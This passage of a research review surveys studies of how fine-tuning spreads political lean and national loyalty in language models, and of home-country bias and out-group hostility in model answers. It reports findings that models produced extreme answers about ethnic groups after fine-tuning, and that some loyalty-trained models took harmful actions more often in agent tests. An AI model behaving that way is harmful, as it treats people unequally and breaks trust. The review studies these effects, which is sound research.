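The averages combine very different rates for different groups. The economics model gave extreme answers about Jewish people 70% of the time but never about gay marriage, whereas the country-music model gave them about Asian people every time and about Jewish people 20% of the time. Because there were only eight prompts, the 95% intervals are wide, from 7% to 48% for the economics model and from 23% to 80% for the country-music model.

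Left-leaning training produced far less of this. The left-leaning economics model gave an extreme answer about 1% of the time and the left-coded music model did so 6% of the time, mostly about white people. Left-leaning models did become more extreme in other ways, such as defending political violence when a prompt pushed them towards it.

Of the eight prompts, the one about immigrants is the most relevant to national loyalty. On it, the economics model gave extreme answers 25% of the time and the country-music model 45%. But the economics model's answer that Graham and colleagues quote is that low-skilled immigration lowers wages and that immigrants cost more in benefits than they pay in taxes. Politicians make this argument openly, and it is quite different from claiming that a race is genetically inferior. The 25% may therefore include answers that are one-sided about policy but show no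 contempt for anyone.

### Training compared with prompting

A developer might try to predict these side effects before training by using few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples in the model's instructions without changing its weights. Graham and colleagues tested this by giving the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from the training data and telling it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every subject. They define amplification as how much more fine-tuning shifts the model than prompting does.

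On economics, prompting shifted the model right almost as much as fine-tuning did, but on the other subjects it hardly did so. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the prompted model left by 0.11, while the fine-tuned model moved right by 0.31. With rightward shifts counted as negative, the amplification was −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42. Averaged over the ten subjects, the fine-tuned model moved right by about 0.2 and the prompted model by about 0.01.

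Left-leaning examples produced much less amplification. Prompting moved the model left by about 0.15 on average, and training moved it by about 0.2. The researchers conclude that prompting, which takes little compute, can show in advance which direction fine-tuning will shift a model. This seems right for the left-leaning data, but a developer who relied on prompting for the right-leaning data would have expected almost no spread beyond economics and would have missed the racist answers.

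One explanation is that GPT-4.1's earlier training makes it less likely to express certain views when they appear only in a prompt, and that fine-tuning weakens this effect. If so, prompting would be least useful for predicting the outputs that developers had tried hardest to prevent, possibly including contempt for foreigners.

### Reasons for caution

The balanced economics data also moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten subjects, by 0.11 on criminal justice and 0.10 on the environment. About a third of the right-leaning model's shift on these subjects might therefore not come from right-leaning answers. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics leans right compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. Training on even-handed answers may also pull a left-leaning model towards the middle, since the balanced model scored 0.50 on the held-out economics questions.

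The balanced model gave no extreme answers to the eight open prompts. But on a separate set of 85 prompts designed to draw out far-right views, both it and the right-leaning model scored 0.28 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original model. In a later run with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning model scored higher, at about 0.40, compared with about 0.29 for the balanced model and 0.14 for the original. Right-leaning content seems to matter, but so does training on academic economics of any kind.

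The problem is worse in Google's Gemma-3 12B, which the researchers tested to check that the effect wasn't specific to GPT-4.1. Training on right-leaning economics moved Gemma's score to the right, from 0.582 to 0.543 (−0.039), which was still left of the midpoint. Training on balanced economics moved it further right (−0.060), so on this measure the right-leaning content explains none of the rightward shift. The result was clearer when Gemma had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, with shifts of −0.179 for right-leaning data and −0.065 for balanced data. Left-leaning data moved Gemma left on both tests.

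Tone also mattered. Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's style, with the same content, reduced the average rightward shift in GPT-4.1 from about 0.20 to 0.13, and extreme answers to the open prompts fell from 28% to 2%. This fits the persona account, since a helpful assistant and an opinionated academic are different characters even when they recommend the same policies. But with a dataset about classical music, extreme answers were slightly more common after training on the assistant-style version (12%) than on the original (7%).

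The left–right scores for answers about hobbies, games and practical skills barely changed in either GPT-4.1 or Gemma, which shows that the judge wasn't finding politics everywhere. The result is little evidence either way about hostility in unrelated tasks, because a left–right score for an answer about jigsaw puzzles doesn't measure whether the model helps some people less than others.

Mixing the 200 partisan economics examples with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and similar subjects weakened the shift in both models. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which still appeared in all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model kept a clear shift only on environment and science. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Chen and colleagues saw at a ratio of 1 to 50, though they used an older model and more openly partisan answers.

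Some of the effect may also be little more than word association. Models trained on right-leaning data became slightly more likely to choose a right turn over a left turn and to stir clockwise, choices unrelated to values.

The confidence intervals describe variation between test questions, and the researchers trained only one GPT-4.1 model on each dataset, so it isn't clear how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. The researchers also chose the test topics by hand. In their conference slides, Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism and that the models seem to adopt personas specific to the data, rather than simply becoming right-wing. For example, the model trained on a classical-music snob's opinions gave right-wing answers about transgender people but moved left on the environment.

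### Sports teams

People often support a sports team because of where they come from, so supporting a team resembles loyalty to a country in a way that holding a view on taxation does not. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether training a model to prefer a team would also change its political views.

Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on a single repeated question, "What's your favorite sports team?" He trained one copy on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. He registered nine political questions in advance and asked the models to answer each with a number from 0 to 9. He then compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible numbers.

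Both fine-tuned models changed, but not as predicted. Their answers were usually similar and had no consistent political direction. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. The original rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5, while the fine-tuned models often rated it at 0. They also occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, which the original was almost certain to rate at 9.

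These numbers probably don't express beliefs. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a score of 1 for gay marriage, some replies defended the score, but others called marriage equality a human right or gave 9 as the intended answer. The coastal model's replies were even less coherent, and one explained a score for abortion with a phrase about anxiety and taco ingredients.

Terry offers two explanations that don't involve politics. The original model normally denies having opinions, so training it to name a favourite may have taught it to express opinions in general. Or the training may have damaged the model enough to make its answers noisy. His data suggests a third explanation. Each dataset gives nearly a hundred different answers to the same question, which trains the model to spread its probability over many options. This might spread out its political ratings too, which is roughly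 what happened.

The experiment had no third copy trained on a mixture of teams from everywhere, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Graham and colleagues cite the study as showing that sports preferences shift political beliefs. That is true only in the sense that the answers changed. The study doesn't support the idea that a model infers a region's politics from its teams and adopts them.

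The failure is still weakly informative. A reader can infer a lot about an author's other views from an answer about tax policy but very little from the name of a team. A bare preference for Norland over Sudria might be closer to the name of a team.

### Distance from the training subject

If a political lean spreads, it presumably weakens as questions get further from the training data, as the similarity account of emergent misalignment would predict. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, found this pattern. The researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations and tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a separate task that measures gender bias. The shifts were smaller on tests less similar in meaning to the training data, but the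 training still affected results on the gender-bias task.

The result for GPT-4.1 is more mixed. Right-leaning economics training moved the model much further on criminal justice than on cultural taste, while left-leaning training moved it equally far on both. Neither subject appeared in the data. Distance in meaning may be the wrong measure of how related two political subjects are. Sentencing policy and tax policy share little vocabulary, but in the United States a person's opinion on one predicts their opinion on the other fairly well.

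*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a second experiment, in which the models learned from synthetic documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as facts. This changed their attitudes on questions directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over into action more readily than facts learned from documents.

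If this holds for military material, a model trained on hostile intelligence reports about Sudria might describe Sudria more negatively without treating Sudrians worse in other work. Training on conversations in which the assistant itself takes Norland's side would be riskier. However, the two experiments differed in subject as well as format, so format may not be the only cause.

### From party to nation

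The political experiments show that training on a few hundred plausible answers can change how a model responds on subjects those answers never mention, and this should also apply to national loyalty. As with the balanced political data, even-handed training on the two countries could look like a shift towards Norland if the model starts out slightly favourable to Sudria.

It is much less certain whether the direction and size of the spread would carry over. American political opinions on different subjects are correlated. Someone who wants lower taxes on capital is more likely than average to want longer prison sentences and fewer environmental rules, and a model that has read a lot of American text can learn these correlations. Loyalty to a country doesn't predict opinions in the same way, because Norland's socialists and its free-market supporters may be equally loyal to Norland. Training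 a model to favour Norland on fishing rights should therefore have little effect on which tax policy it recommends.

This suggests that national loyalty would spread to fewer subjects than party ideology does. But the opinions that go along with strong national loyalty could include views about foreigners, immigration and the use of force, so even a narrow spread might affect foreigners. An American left–right scale would measure such views badly.

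The existing evidence on foreign subjects is inconsistent. GPT-4.1 moved right by 0.27 on non-Western politics after learning the country music fan's tastes, but Gemma moved left by 0.10 after the same training. Graham and colleagues scored Gemma separately on Chinese politics, where training on right-leaning economics shifted its score by −0.05 and training on country music shifted it by −0.02. These scores measure political lean in answers about other countries, so a model could move right without any change in its regard for the people who live there.

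An assigned national identity may also influence a model less than party does. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that language models tend towards American values, and that instructing them to adopt a Chinese identity reduced this only slightly. But the GPT-4.1 comparison showed that training can have a much larger effect than instructions.

The experiment closest to national-loyalty training is in Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that EdgeRunner AI adapted for military use, to follow a written constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and be pro-America. In one version, the constitution derived the other four rules from America's interests. For example, the model was to avoid harm because America's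 lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

When asked to choose between an American and a foreign company, the trained models almost always chose the American one, which the original model rarely did. When asked to explain, the model whose rules were based on American interests cited outcomes for America. A developer can therefore use ordinary methods to train a model to favour a country, and Khursheed and colleagues point out that the same methods could make it favour any other country.

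None of the models became broadly misaligned the way models trained on insecure code do. Another test gave models acting as agents the chance to do something harmful. The model whose rules all served America behaved about as well as the original. Models trained on two other versions, which contained the same pro-America rule but justified the rules differently or not at all, took harmful actions somewhat more often.

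This is the best available evidence that a model can favour a nation without becoming generally malicious, but it is limited. The same constitution also contained rules about being honest and avoiding harm, which may have prevented damage that the loyalty rule alone would have caused. The researchers trained only one model on each version. Their main results also don't compare how the models treat Americans and foreigners as people, and a model that prefers Ford to Toyota may still value Japanese and American lives equally.

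Further reinforcement learning also often eroded the pro-America preference, even when it still rewarded following the constitution. The preference for American cheeses mostly survived, and Khursheed and colleagues don't establish why the two differed. A supplier that added loyalty early and then trained the model on other skills could therefore deliver one less partial than it intended, and would need to measure the preference again at the end.

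## Do models take the side of the country that made them?

Khursheed and colleagues used a written rule to train a model to favour America. A model could also come to favour a country without one, from its training text or from the people who rated its answers. Any national-loyalty training would then start from a model that already favoured a country.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for a lean toward the home country in seven pairs of models. Each pair is a base model and the assistant its developer made from it by post-training. Three of the developers are Western (Mistral AI in France, and Meta and Google in the United States) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). Both models in a pair share the same pre-training, so a difference in how they judge countries should come from post-training.

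The test uses 79 short accounts of disputes, with blanks for the names of two countries. In one of them, a military aircraft from the first country enters the airspace of the second, which shoots it down and kills the crew. The first country says the incursion was a navigation error, and the second says it was deliberate. The researchers filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries, in both orders, and wrote each type of dispute in two versions so that the country named first was not always the aggressor. They ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

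The researchers asked which country in each dispute acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it picks China both times, it is probably reacting to a word or to the order of the options. The researchers therefore kept only the 31 accounts for which the two answers named different countries in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Choosing test items by the models' answers could exaggerate the effect, but the effect was in the same direction when they lowered the threshold to 50%, which kept 75 of the 79 accounts.

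### What the scores mean

The models answered with a letter, A or B, and the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to each letter. They report this in log-odds:

log-odds for China = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means an even split, a positive score favours China, and a negative score favours the other country. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so +3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

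Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. In English, the base model scored −0.15, which is odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of choosing China. The assistant scored +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21 (e^3.06, where 3.06 is the difference between the two scores). The paper's abstract gives the shift as 18-fold, but that figure is the assistant's odds, not the change from the base model. These scores are averages over many disputes, and the model's preference in any one could be much weaker or stronger.

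The other Chinese-made models changed less:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Meta's Llama 3 ended at −0.96, Google's Gemma 4 at −1.01 and Mistral at −2.77.

Six of the seven families moved towards their maker's side, and Yi moved away from it. With so few families, this could be luck. If each were equally likely to move in either direction, at least six of the seven would move the same way 16 times in 128, a p-value of 0.125. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives 0.032, but it assumes every measurement is accurate, and some are doubtful. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Baichuan's +0.17 is too small to distinguish from zero,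 and GLM went from disfavouring China to roughly neutral.

### When the model barely answers

Bladon and Bent use "compliance" to mean the total probability a model gives to A and B. Suppose a model gives A 3%, B 1%, and the other 96% to openings such as "Both countries". The model would rarely choose A, yet the log-odds of +1.1 suggest a clear preference for it. A score means much less when compliance is low, because it compares two answers the model was unlikely to give.

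Compliance was at least 97% for eleven of the fourteen models, but only 0.04% for the Mistral base model and 9% for the Mistral assistant in English. The largest Western shift, Mistral's, therefore compares two sets of answers that the models would rarely have given. The Llama assistant's compliance in English was 55%, which is usable but not good.

The measurements for two of the Chinese assistants needed a correction. GLM begins every reply with a line break, so it gave A and B almost no probability as its first output. When the researchers supplied the line break and measured what came next, compliance rose above 90%. Yi often begins with an opening bracket, and supplying that had the same effect. Without the correction, Yi would have appeared to move towards China, and all seven families would have fitted the pattern.

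Another problem with GLM is that its base model, unlike the others, already had strong preferences between countries, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had mixed some assistant-style training into the model it released as a base. If so, GLM's shift doesn't measure the effect of post-training, and it shouldn't count as one of the six.

The Qwen result is much firmer, since both Qwen models complied about 99% of the time. Changing the wording of the question altered the size of Qwen's preference but never its direction. Telling the model to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score in China's favour from 3.09 to 1.37 when asked who acted more justifiably, and from 3.11 to 1.99 when asked who acted less justifiably.

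Even here, the base model's neutral score has more than one possible explanation. The model may have had no preference, or the test may have failed to bring one out. The persona account suggests that the model might instead be averaging over many possible speakers, from Chinese diplomats to American columnists, whose opinions roughly cancel out. Post-training would then have selected one of these speakers rather than created a new opinion.

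It isn't known which part of Alibaba's post-training was responsible, or whether the company intended the result. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* notes that the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, but that requirement doesn't obviously determine whom a model should blame for an airspace incident. The effect could also be a by-product of training for helpfulness or caution.

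### Loyalty to China or hostility to its rivals

Qwen's preference for China depended heavily on the other country in the dispute:

| Opponent | Log-odds in China's favour |
|---|---|
| Japan | +4.39 |
| United States | +4.34 |
| France | +4.24 |
| Australia | +3.99 |
| Canada | +2.79 |
| Venezuela | +1.11 |
| Indonesia | +0.78 |

Qwen's preference for China varies widely with the opposing country, whereas a model that was loyal to China and indifferent between all other countries should favour China by about the same amount against each. Suppose that every country has its own score, and that the model's preference in a dispute is the difference between the two scores. Indonesia would then be 0.78 below China and Japan 4.39 below, which puts Indonesia 3.61 above Japan. Qwen would side with Indonesia against Japan at odds of about 37 to 1, in a dispute that had nothing to do with China. Bladon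 and Bent call the pattern "an anti-Western gradient dressed as pro-China". Real preferences may not add up so neatly, but if they did, most of the pattern would come from a low regard for Western-aligned states.

Their test with invented countries points to a mixture of the two. Four of the eight made-up names sound as if they belong to a particular culture. Qwen's favourite was the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong (+0.88), and its least favourite was the English-sounding Bretherland (−1.03). Mistral reversed this, with Bretherland at the top. The models can't have learned any facts about these countries, so the preference must have carried over from real ones through the sound of the name. For national-loyalty training, this would mean a preference about two named states could extend to anything that sounds as if it comes from one of them.

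Yi favoured China against the United States (+1.43) and slightly against Japan, but sided against China in disputes with Canada, France, Indonesia, Venezuela and Australia. Baichuan favoured China only against Venezuela and Indonesia, nearly the opposite of Qwen's pattern. These differences make it hard to identify a bias that Chinese models share.

The Western models don't look especially loyal either. The study counts any move against China as a move towards the maker's side, but all three sided against China most strongly when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least strongly when its opponent was the United States. American models loyal to America should show the opposite pattern. They may have learned a bias against China, or in favour of whichever state is less powerful. The French-made Mistral disfavoured France when tested in English (−1.46) and favoured it only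 in French (+0.45), though its low compliance in English makes the size of that difference uncertain.

Qwen's preference for China also varied by language in a way that simple loyalty doesn't predict. It was +2.91 in English, +1.92 in Chinese and about +0.9 in French. Bladon and Bent suggest that the English score was already so high that Chinese couldn't raise it, but that would better explain an unchanged score than a lower one. Five of the seven assistants favoured China more when tested in Chinese, but so did all seven base models, and the assistants' shifts weren't reliably larger (p = 0.66). Claude translated the scenarios, so quirks of the translation may account for some of the differences between languages.

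None of this measures how much the models value Japanese or Indonesian lives, which needs a test of its own.

### Longer answers

People who ask about a conflict usually want more than a one-letter answer. Bladon and Bent had each model write one or two sentences of reasoning before choosing, and repeated this 60 times per model. Nearly all of the answers ended in a clear choice.

Qwen's choices showed almost no preference for China, averaging +0.03 on a scale from −1 (always against China) to +1 (always for it). This was because Qwen tended to choose whichever country was option B and then justify that choice. For example, it wrote that China's action was more justified when China was B, but that Indonesia's was when the order was swapped. The probabilities behind the choices still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1 (+0.84 in log-odds). This preference was much weaker than the main result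 suggests, and a reader of the answers might not have noticed it.

Mistral averaged −0.50 on the same scale, so it chose against China about three times out of four. Gemma averaged −0.42 and Llama 0.00. Mistral's lean against China is therefore probably real, despite its low compliance in the main test. But we can't attribute it to post-training without the same exercise for the base models.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) studied full-length answers from seven newer models, again from American, European and Chinese companies. The researchers wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other violations of international law. They gave each model each selected scenario twice, swapping the two countries' roles the second time. The model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. In one scenario, an army abducts children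 and forces them to fight. Mistral's answer considered whether this might be genocide when Azerbaijan was the aggressor, but didn't mention genocide when Armenia was.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers and scored from 0 to 15 how much they differed in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. Any two long answers differ somewhat, and rewording just the first line of the prompt produced a score of about 2.5, compared with 3.8 for exchanging countries that were in conflict or had political tensions. The researchers therefore also used invented countries, and real ones with no recent conflict, as controls. All seven models' answers differed more for the countries in conflict or tension than for the controls.

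Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps, and they were most uneven when China was involved. Their scores were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher for pairs that included China than for other pairs, whereas no other model's rose by more than 0.55. This fits the earlier result for Qwen 2.5, but it doesn't hold for Chinese models in general, because MiniMax-M2.7, from another Chinese company, didn't show it.

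Some of what looks like national bias, however, may be a model's tendency to correct hypothetical cases that it treats as implausible. In 22% of pairs, the smaller of the two Qwen models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, for example by objecting that the events had not happened. Leaving out pairs with a rejected premise reduced its score from 4.96 to 3.27, and telling the model to accept the stated facts also reduced the score.

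Abboud and colleagues also recorded which country the answers favoured. Across all seven models, it was the United States in 76% of the China–US pairs that favoured either country. Three of the seven models are Chinese, so it doesn't look like models favour the country that made them, though the researchers don't report results for each model. Bias in Claude may also have contributed. When the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude in a small sample, the share of answers that favoured China rose from 21% to 46%, which is nearly even.

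They also tested loyalty to the user by opening the prompt with a line such as "I'm a law student from [country]", naming one of the two countries. This often changed the answer, but not consistently in favour of the user's country. The share of answers that moved towards the user's country exceeded the share that moved away by 0.03 to 0.12, and only the larger Qwen model's difference, 0.12, was statistically significant. A soldier's stated nationality would therefore probably not be enough to make an ordinary model take his country's side.

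### Whose values the answers resemble

If post-training gave models their makers' national outlook, Chinese models should answer surveys the way Chinese people do. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people from both countries on two surveys. One covers moral principles such as fairness and loyalty, and the other covers whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

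All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey of justified acts, the researchers measured how closely a model's pattern of answers matched each person's, with 1 as a perfect match. The match was about 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. On the survey of moral principles, the maker's country made no detectable difference.

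Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found something similar with three models from the United States, Poland and China. They asked each model to answer as 63 types of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, and compared the spread of answers with real survey data. None of the models was closest to its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was furthest from Chinese respondents. Its score of 0.436, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference), was the worst for any combination of model and country. But Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the other two models, so it may have been worse at playing the roles.

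These results limit what we can conclude from Qwen's answers about conflicts, but they don't contradict those answers. A larger version of Qwen 2.5 was among the ten Chinese models that answered like Americans, while the small version sided with China. A model's answers, like a person's, can evidently combine liberal views about divorce with support for their own government in a dispute. A buyer who checked only a model's general values would miss this kind of partiality.

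Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned each model on survey answers from the five types of people it had represented worst. For the Polish model, these five were all American, and the training cut their average error by 17%. Afterwards, the five types it represented worst were all elderly Chinese people. Some change in the ranking is inevitable when the worst cases improve, but the researchers concluded from a breakdown by country that the training had moved the error around rather than removed it. Training a model to represent one nation better could make it represent another worse, even if the training data contains nothing about the other nation.

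### Facts that change with the language

The language of a question can affect what a model leaves out. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who invented things that more than one country claims credit for, such as the radio, the telephone and the aeroplane. They asked about 21 disputes in twelve languages and collected about 76,000 answers. For each claimed inventor, they compared how often the models mentioned that person when asked in the language of the country that claims them and when asked in the other eleven.

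| Claimant | In the claimant's national language | In other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio, Russian) | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing, Chinese) | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane, Portuguese) | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci (telephone, Italian) | 89% | 83% |
| Wright (aeroplane, English) | 99% | 98% |
| Newton (calculus, English) | 100% | 100% |

Asking in the national language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80 on average, with a 95% interval from 1.33 to 2.43. Answers in that language weren't longer, so the models weren't just listing more names. The famous English-speaking claimants appeared almost regardless of language, so it mattered mostly for their rivals.

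Most answers said that the invention was disputed, so mentioning Popov didn't necessarily mean crediting him with it. Only 4.6% presented one claimant as settled fact and left out the rest, but the share was 24% for insulin, where Canada's Frederick Banting has a Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu. These one-sided answers made up 3.1% of the total when the question named two claimants and 11.2% when it simply asked "Who invented it?" People who already know about the dispute are therefore less likely to get a one-sided answer.

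The study can't show whether models favour their maker's inventors, because only one dispute had a main claimant from China. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this and don't report the comparison. The study does show that a country's version of history can become more prominent without anyone training the model to be loyal. The models usually replied in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of reading a language from the effect of writing in it.

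Recommendations can shift in a similar way. *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 advised a student on where to apply. It gave Beijing's Tsinghua University 7 out of 10 in English but 10 out of 10 in Chinese, where it also left out the disadvantages. GPT-3.5 is American and long out of date. The newer models in the study, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed less bias in English but still tended to favour local options in other languages.

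The language of the questions can distort tests of national-loyalty training. If Norland's developers tested their model in English before the training and in Norlandish afterwards, the answers might favour Norland more the second time purely because of the language. They would need to ask the same questions in the same languages both times.

### Models adapted for Ukraine and Russia

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of factual slant in rival national models, and it concerns the war in Ukraine. It compares four versions of Google's Gemma 3: Google's own release; Lapa, which its developers fine-tuned for Ukrainian; Saiga, a Russian-language counterpart; and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukrainian users.

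The researchers chose ten Russian claims about the war and Ukrainian history, including that Ukrainians and Russians are one people, that the government in Kyiv is a Nazi regime, and that the killings in Bucha did not happen as reported. They asked each model to divide 100% between the Russian claim and the opposing, well-documented position. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, requesting a careful comparison of arguments in one version of the prompt and a quick answer in the other.

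With the careful prompt in Russian, the Russian model, Saiga, resisted the Russian claims most and the Ukrainian model, Lapa, resisted them least, the opposite of what one would expect if models sided with their own country. Saiga gave the documented position 78% on average, the original Gemma gave it 70%, and Lapa gave it 50.5%. On the claim about a Nazi regime, Saiga gave the documented position 95% and Lapa 30%. Both models listed much the same facts, but Saiga described the Russian arguments as propaganda, and Lapa treated them as respectable historical counterarguments.

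The authors call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but it depends on a single model. The other Ukrainian-oriented model, MamayLM, resisted the Russian claims almost exactly as well as the Russian model, Saiga, averaging 77.5% on the same prompts.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa learned mostly from literary and everyday Ukrainian, and that Saiga's training data contained more political journalism, some of which argues against these claims. This is plausible, but they infer it from the results. They also suggest that Lapa may know too little Russian to argue well in it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lapa also scored lowest of the four in Ukrainian, and did slightly worse in Ukrainian than in English.

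The percentages warrant some caution. Answering the careful prompt in Russian, the original Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, but gave that position only 35%. With the quick prompt, it gave 75%. MamayLM's answers in Russian also changed a lot between the two prompts. The researchers repeated every question five times, but with settings that made the model give the same percentage each time, so the repetitions don't show how much small changes of wording would affect the answers.

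Neither Lapa nor Saiga is a clear case of national-loyalty training, since adapting a model to a language doesn't train it to serve a state. A developer who wanted a loyal model would presumably choose the political content of the data, and that might well have produced a model that sided with its country. But the comparison shows that a model's language and intended users are poor predictors of which side its answers will support.

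The models' answers were harder to shift on some facts than on others. All four models gave 75% to the documented position on the annexation of Crimea when asked carefully in Russian, and Lapa never went below 60% on Bucha. Both subjects have an extensive record in international law and forensic investigation, which the paper suggests is why the answers held up. If so, training that favours one state would probably slant a model's answers first on events with a thin or disputed record, such as who fired first in a recent border clash.

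## Does giving a model a group identity make it hostile to outsiders?

Qwen's answers about conflicts favoured China and seemed to show low regard for countries such as Japan. Social psychologists treat these as separate attitudes. In-group favouritism means treating one's own group better, while out-group hostility goes beyond that preference to treating or judging another group worse. Training a model for national loyalty requires only favouritism, so it matters whether hostility tends to come with it.

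Favouring one's own group is easy to confuse with treating outsiders worse, because both produce a gap between the groups. Suppose a Norland aid officer normally gives each family five boxes of food. If she gives Norland families seven and Sudrian families five, she favours her own group without treating Sudrians worse. If she gives Norland families five and Sudrian families three, she is treating Sudrians worse. The gap is two boxes in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by knowing how many boxes she gives families whose nationality she doesn't know. Many experiments on models lack such a baseline.

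### Favouritism and hostility in people

*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 article by the psychologist Brewer on "ingroup love and outgroup hate" to make the point that a gap in how two groups are treated may reflect warmth towards one, harsh judgement of the other, or both. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) similarly summarizes the psychological literature as saying that love of one's own group doesn't have to come before hatred of another, but that hostility may emerge when the groups are in conflict.

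The kind of attachment also matters. People high in collective narcissism, an irrational belief in their group's greatness, tend to disparage other groups more, while people who think well of their group without this belief tend to be less negative about outsiders. If patriotism follows the same pattern, a Norlander who is proud of her country's schools may be no more hostile to Sudrians than anyone else, but one who insists that Norland is the greatest nation probably is. The findings are correlations, so they don't show that one attitude causes the other.

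Human text includes many patriots, only some of whom are hostile to foreigners. Which kind a model imitates after national-loyalty training presumably depends on the kind found in that training data. Military and intelligence documents are mostly about conflict, the setting in which people are most likely to combine favouritism with hostility.

### "We are" and "They are"

The largest study of these attitudes in models used a very simple test. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". A separate program labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then calculated two odds ratios, adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary:

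in-group solidarity = odds that a "We are" sentence is positive ÷ odds that a "They are" sentence is positive

out-group hostility = odds that a "They are" sentence is negative ÷ odds that a "We are" sentence is negative

Fifty-six of the models could complete "We are" and "They are" without further instructions. Of these, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility, with pooled odds ratios of 1.93 and 2.15, where 1 means no difference. The paper describes the second figure as negative sentences being 115% more likely, but it is the odds that rise by 115%, not the probability. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, an odds ratio of 2.15 would make about 35% of its "They are" sentences negative.

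The models probably learned this from people. In samples of pre-training web text, the same two ratios were 1.68 and 1.70, and most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

Post-training seems to reduce the bias. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions or match human preferences mostly had ratios below 2, and several showed no significant bias on one of the two measures. But these models needed a longer prompt, which may account for some of the difference. In real conversations with chatbots, the models' sentences still had ratios of 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility. Their users had a higher hostility ratio, 2.58.

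Most of these models are very old, but Liu, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten Chinese models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 297,600 Mandarin sentences, some about "we" and "they" in general and some about 240 social groups. The base models showed more hostility than solidarity. In the instruction-tuned models, many of the odds ratios were only 1.0 to 1.2. Differences in toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) persisted more than differences in positive and negative tone.

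A basic weakness of the test is that "They are" doesn't name anyone. Businesses often write "We are" when advertising themselves, so some of the solidarity may come from marketing text. Both measures also compare "we" with "they" and have no neutral baseline. A model could score high on hostility because it rarely writes anything negative about "us", even if it writes no more negatively about "them" than about people in general.

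### Training on partisan posts

Hu and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which is more relevant to national loyalty because it changed the models' weights. They further trained twelve small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families to predict the text of Twitter posts by American Republicans or Democrats, using one pass through the posts.

Solidarity and hostility both increased, and hostility increased more. The odds ratio for solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and for hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. If a model wrote 20% of its "We are" sentences negatively, this increase in hostility would raise the negative share of its "They are" sentences from about 31% to about 62%. The paper says the models became roughly five times more hostile, but dividing the two hostility ratios gives about 3.6.

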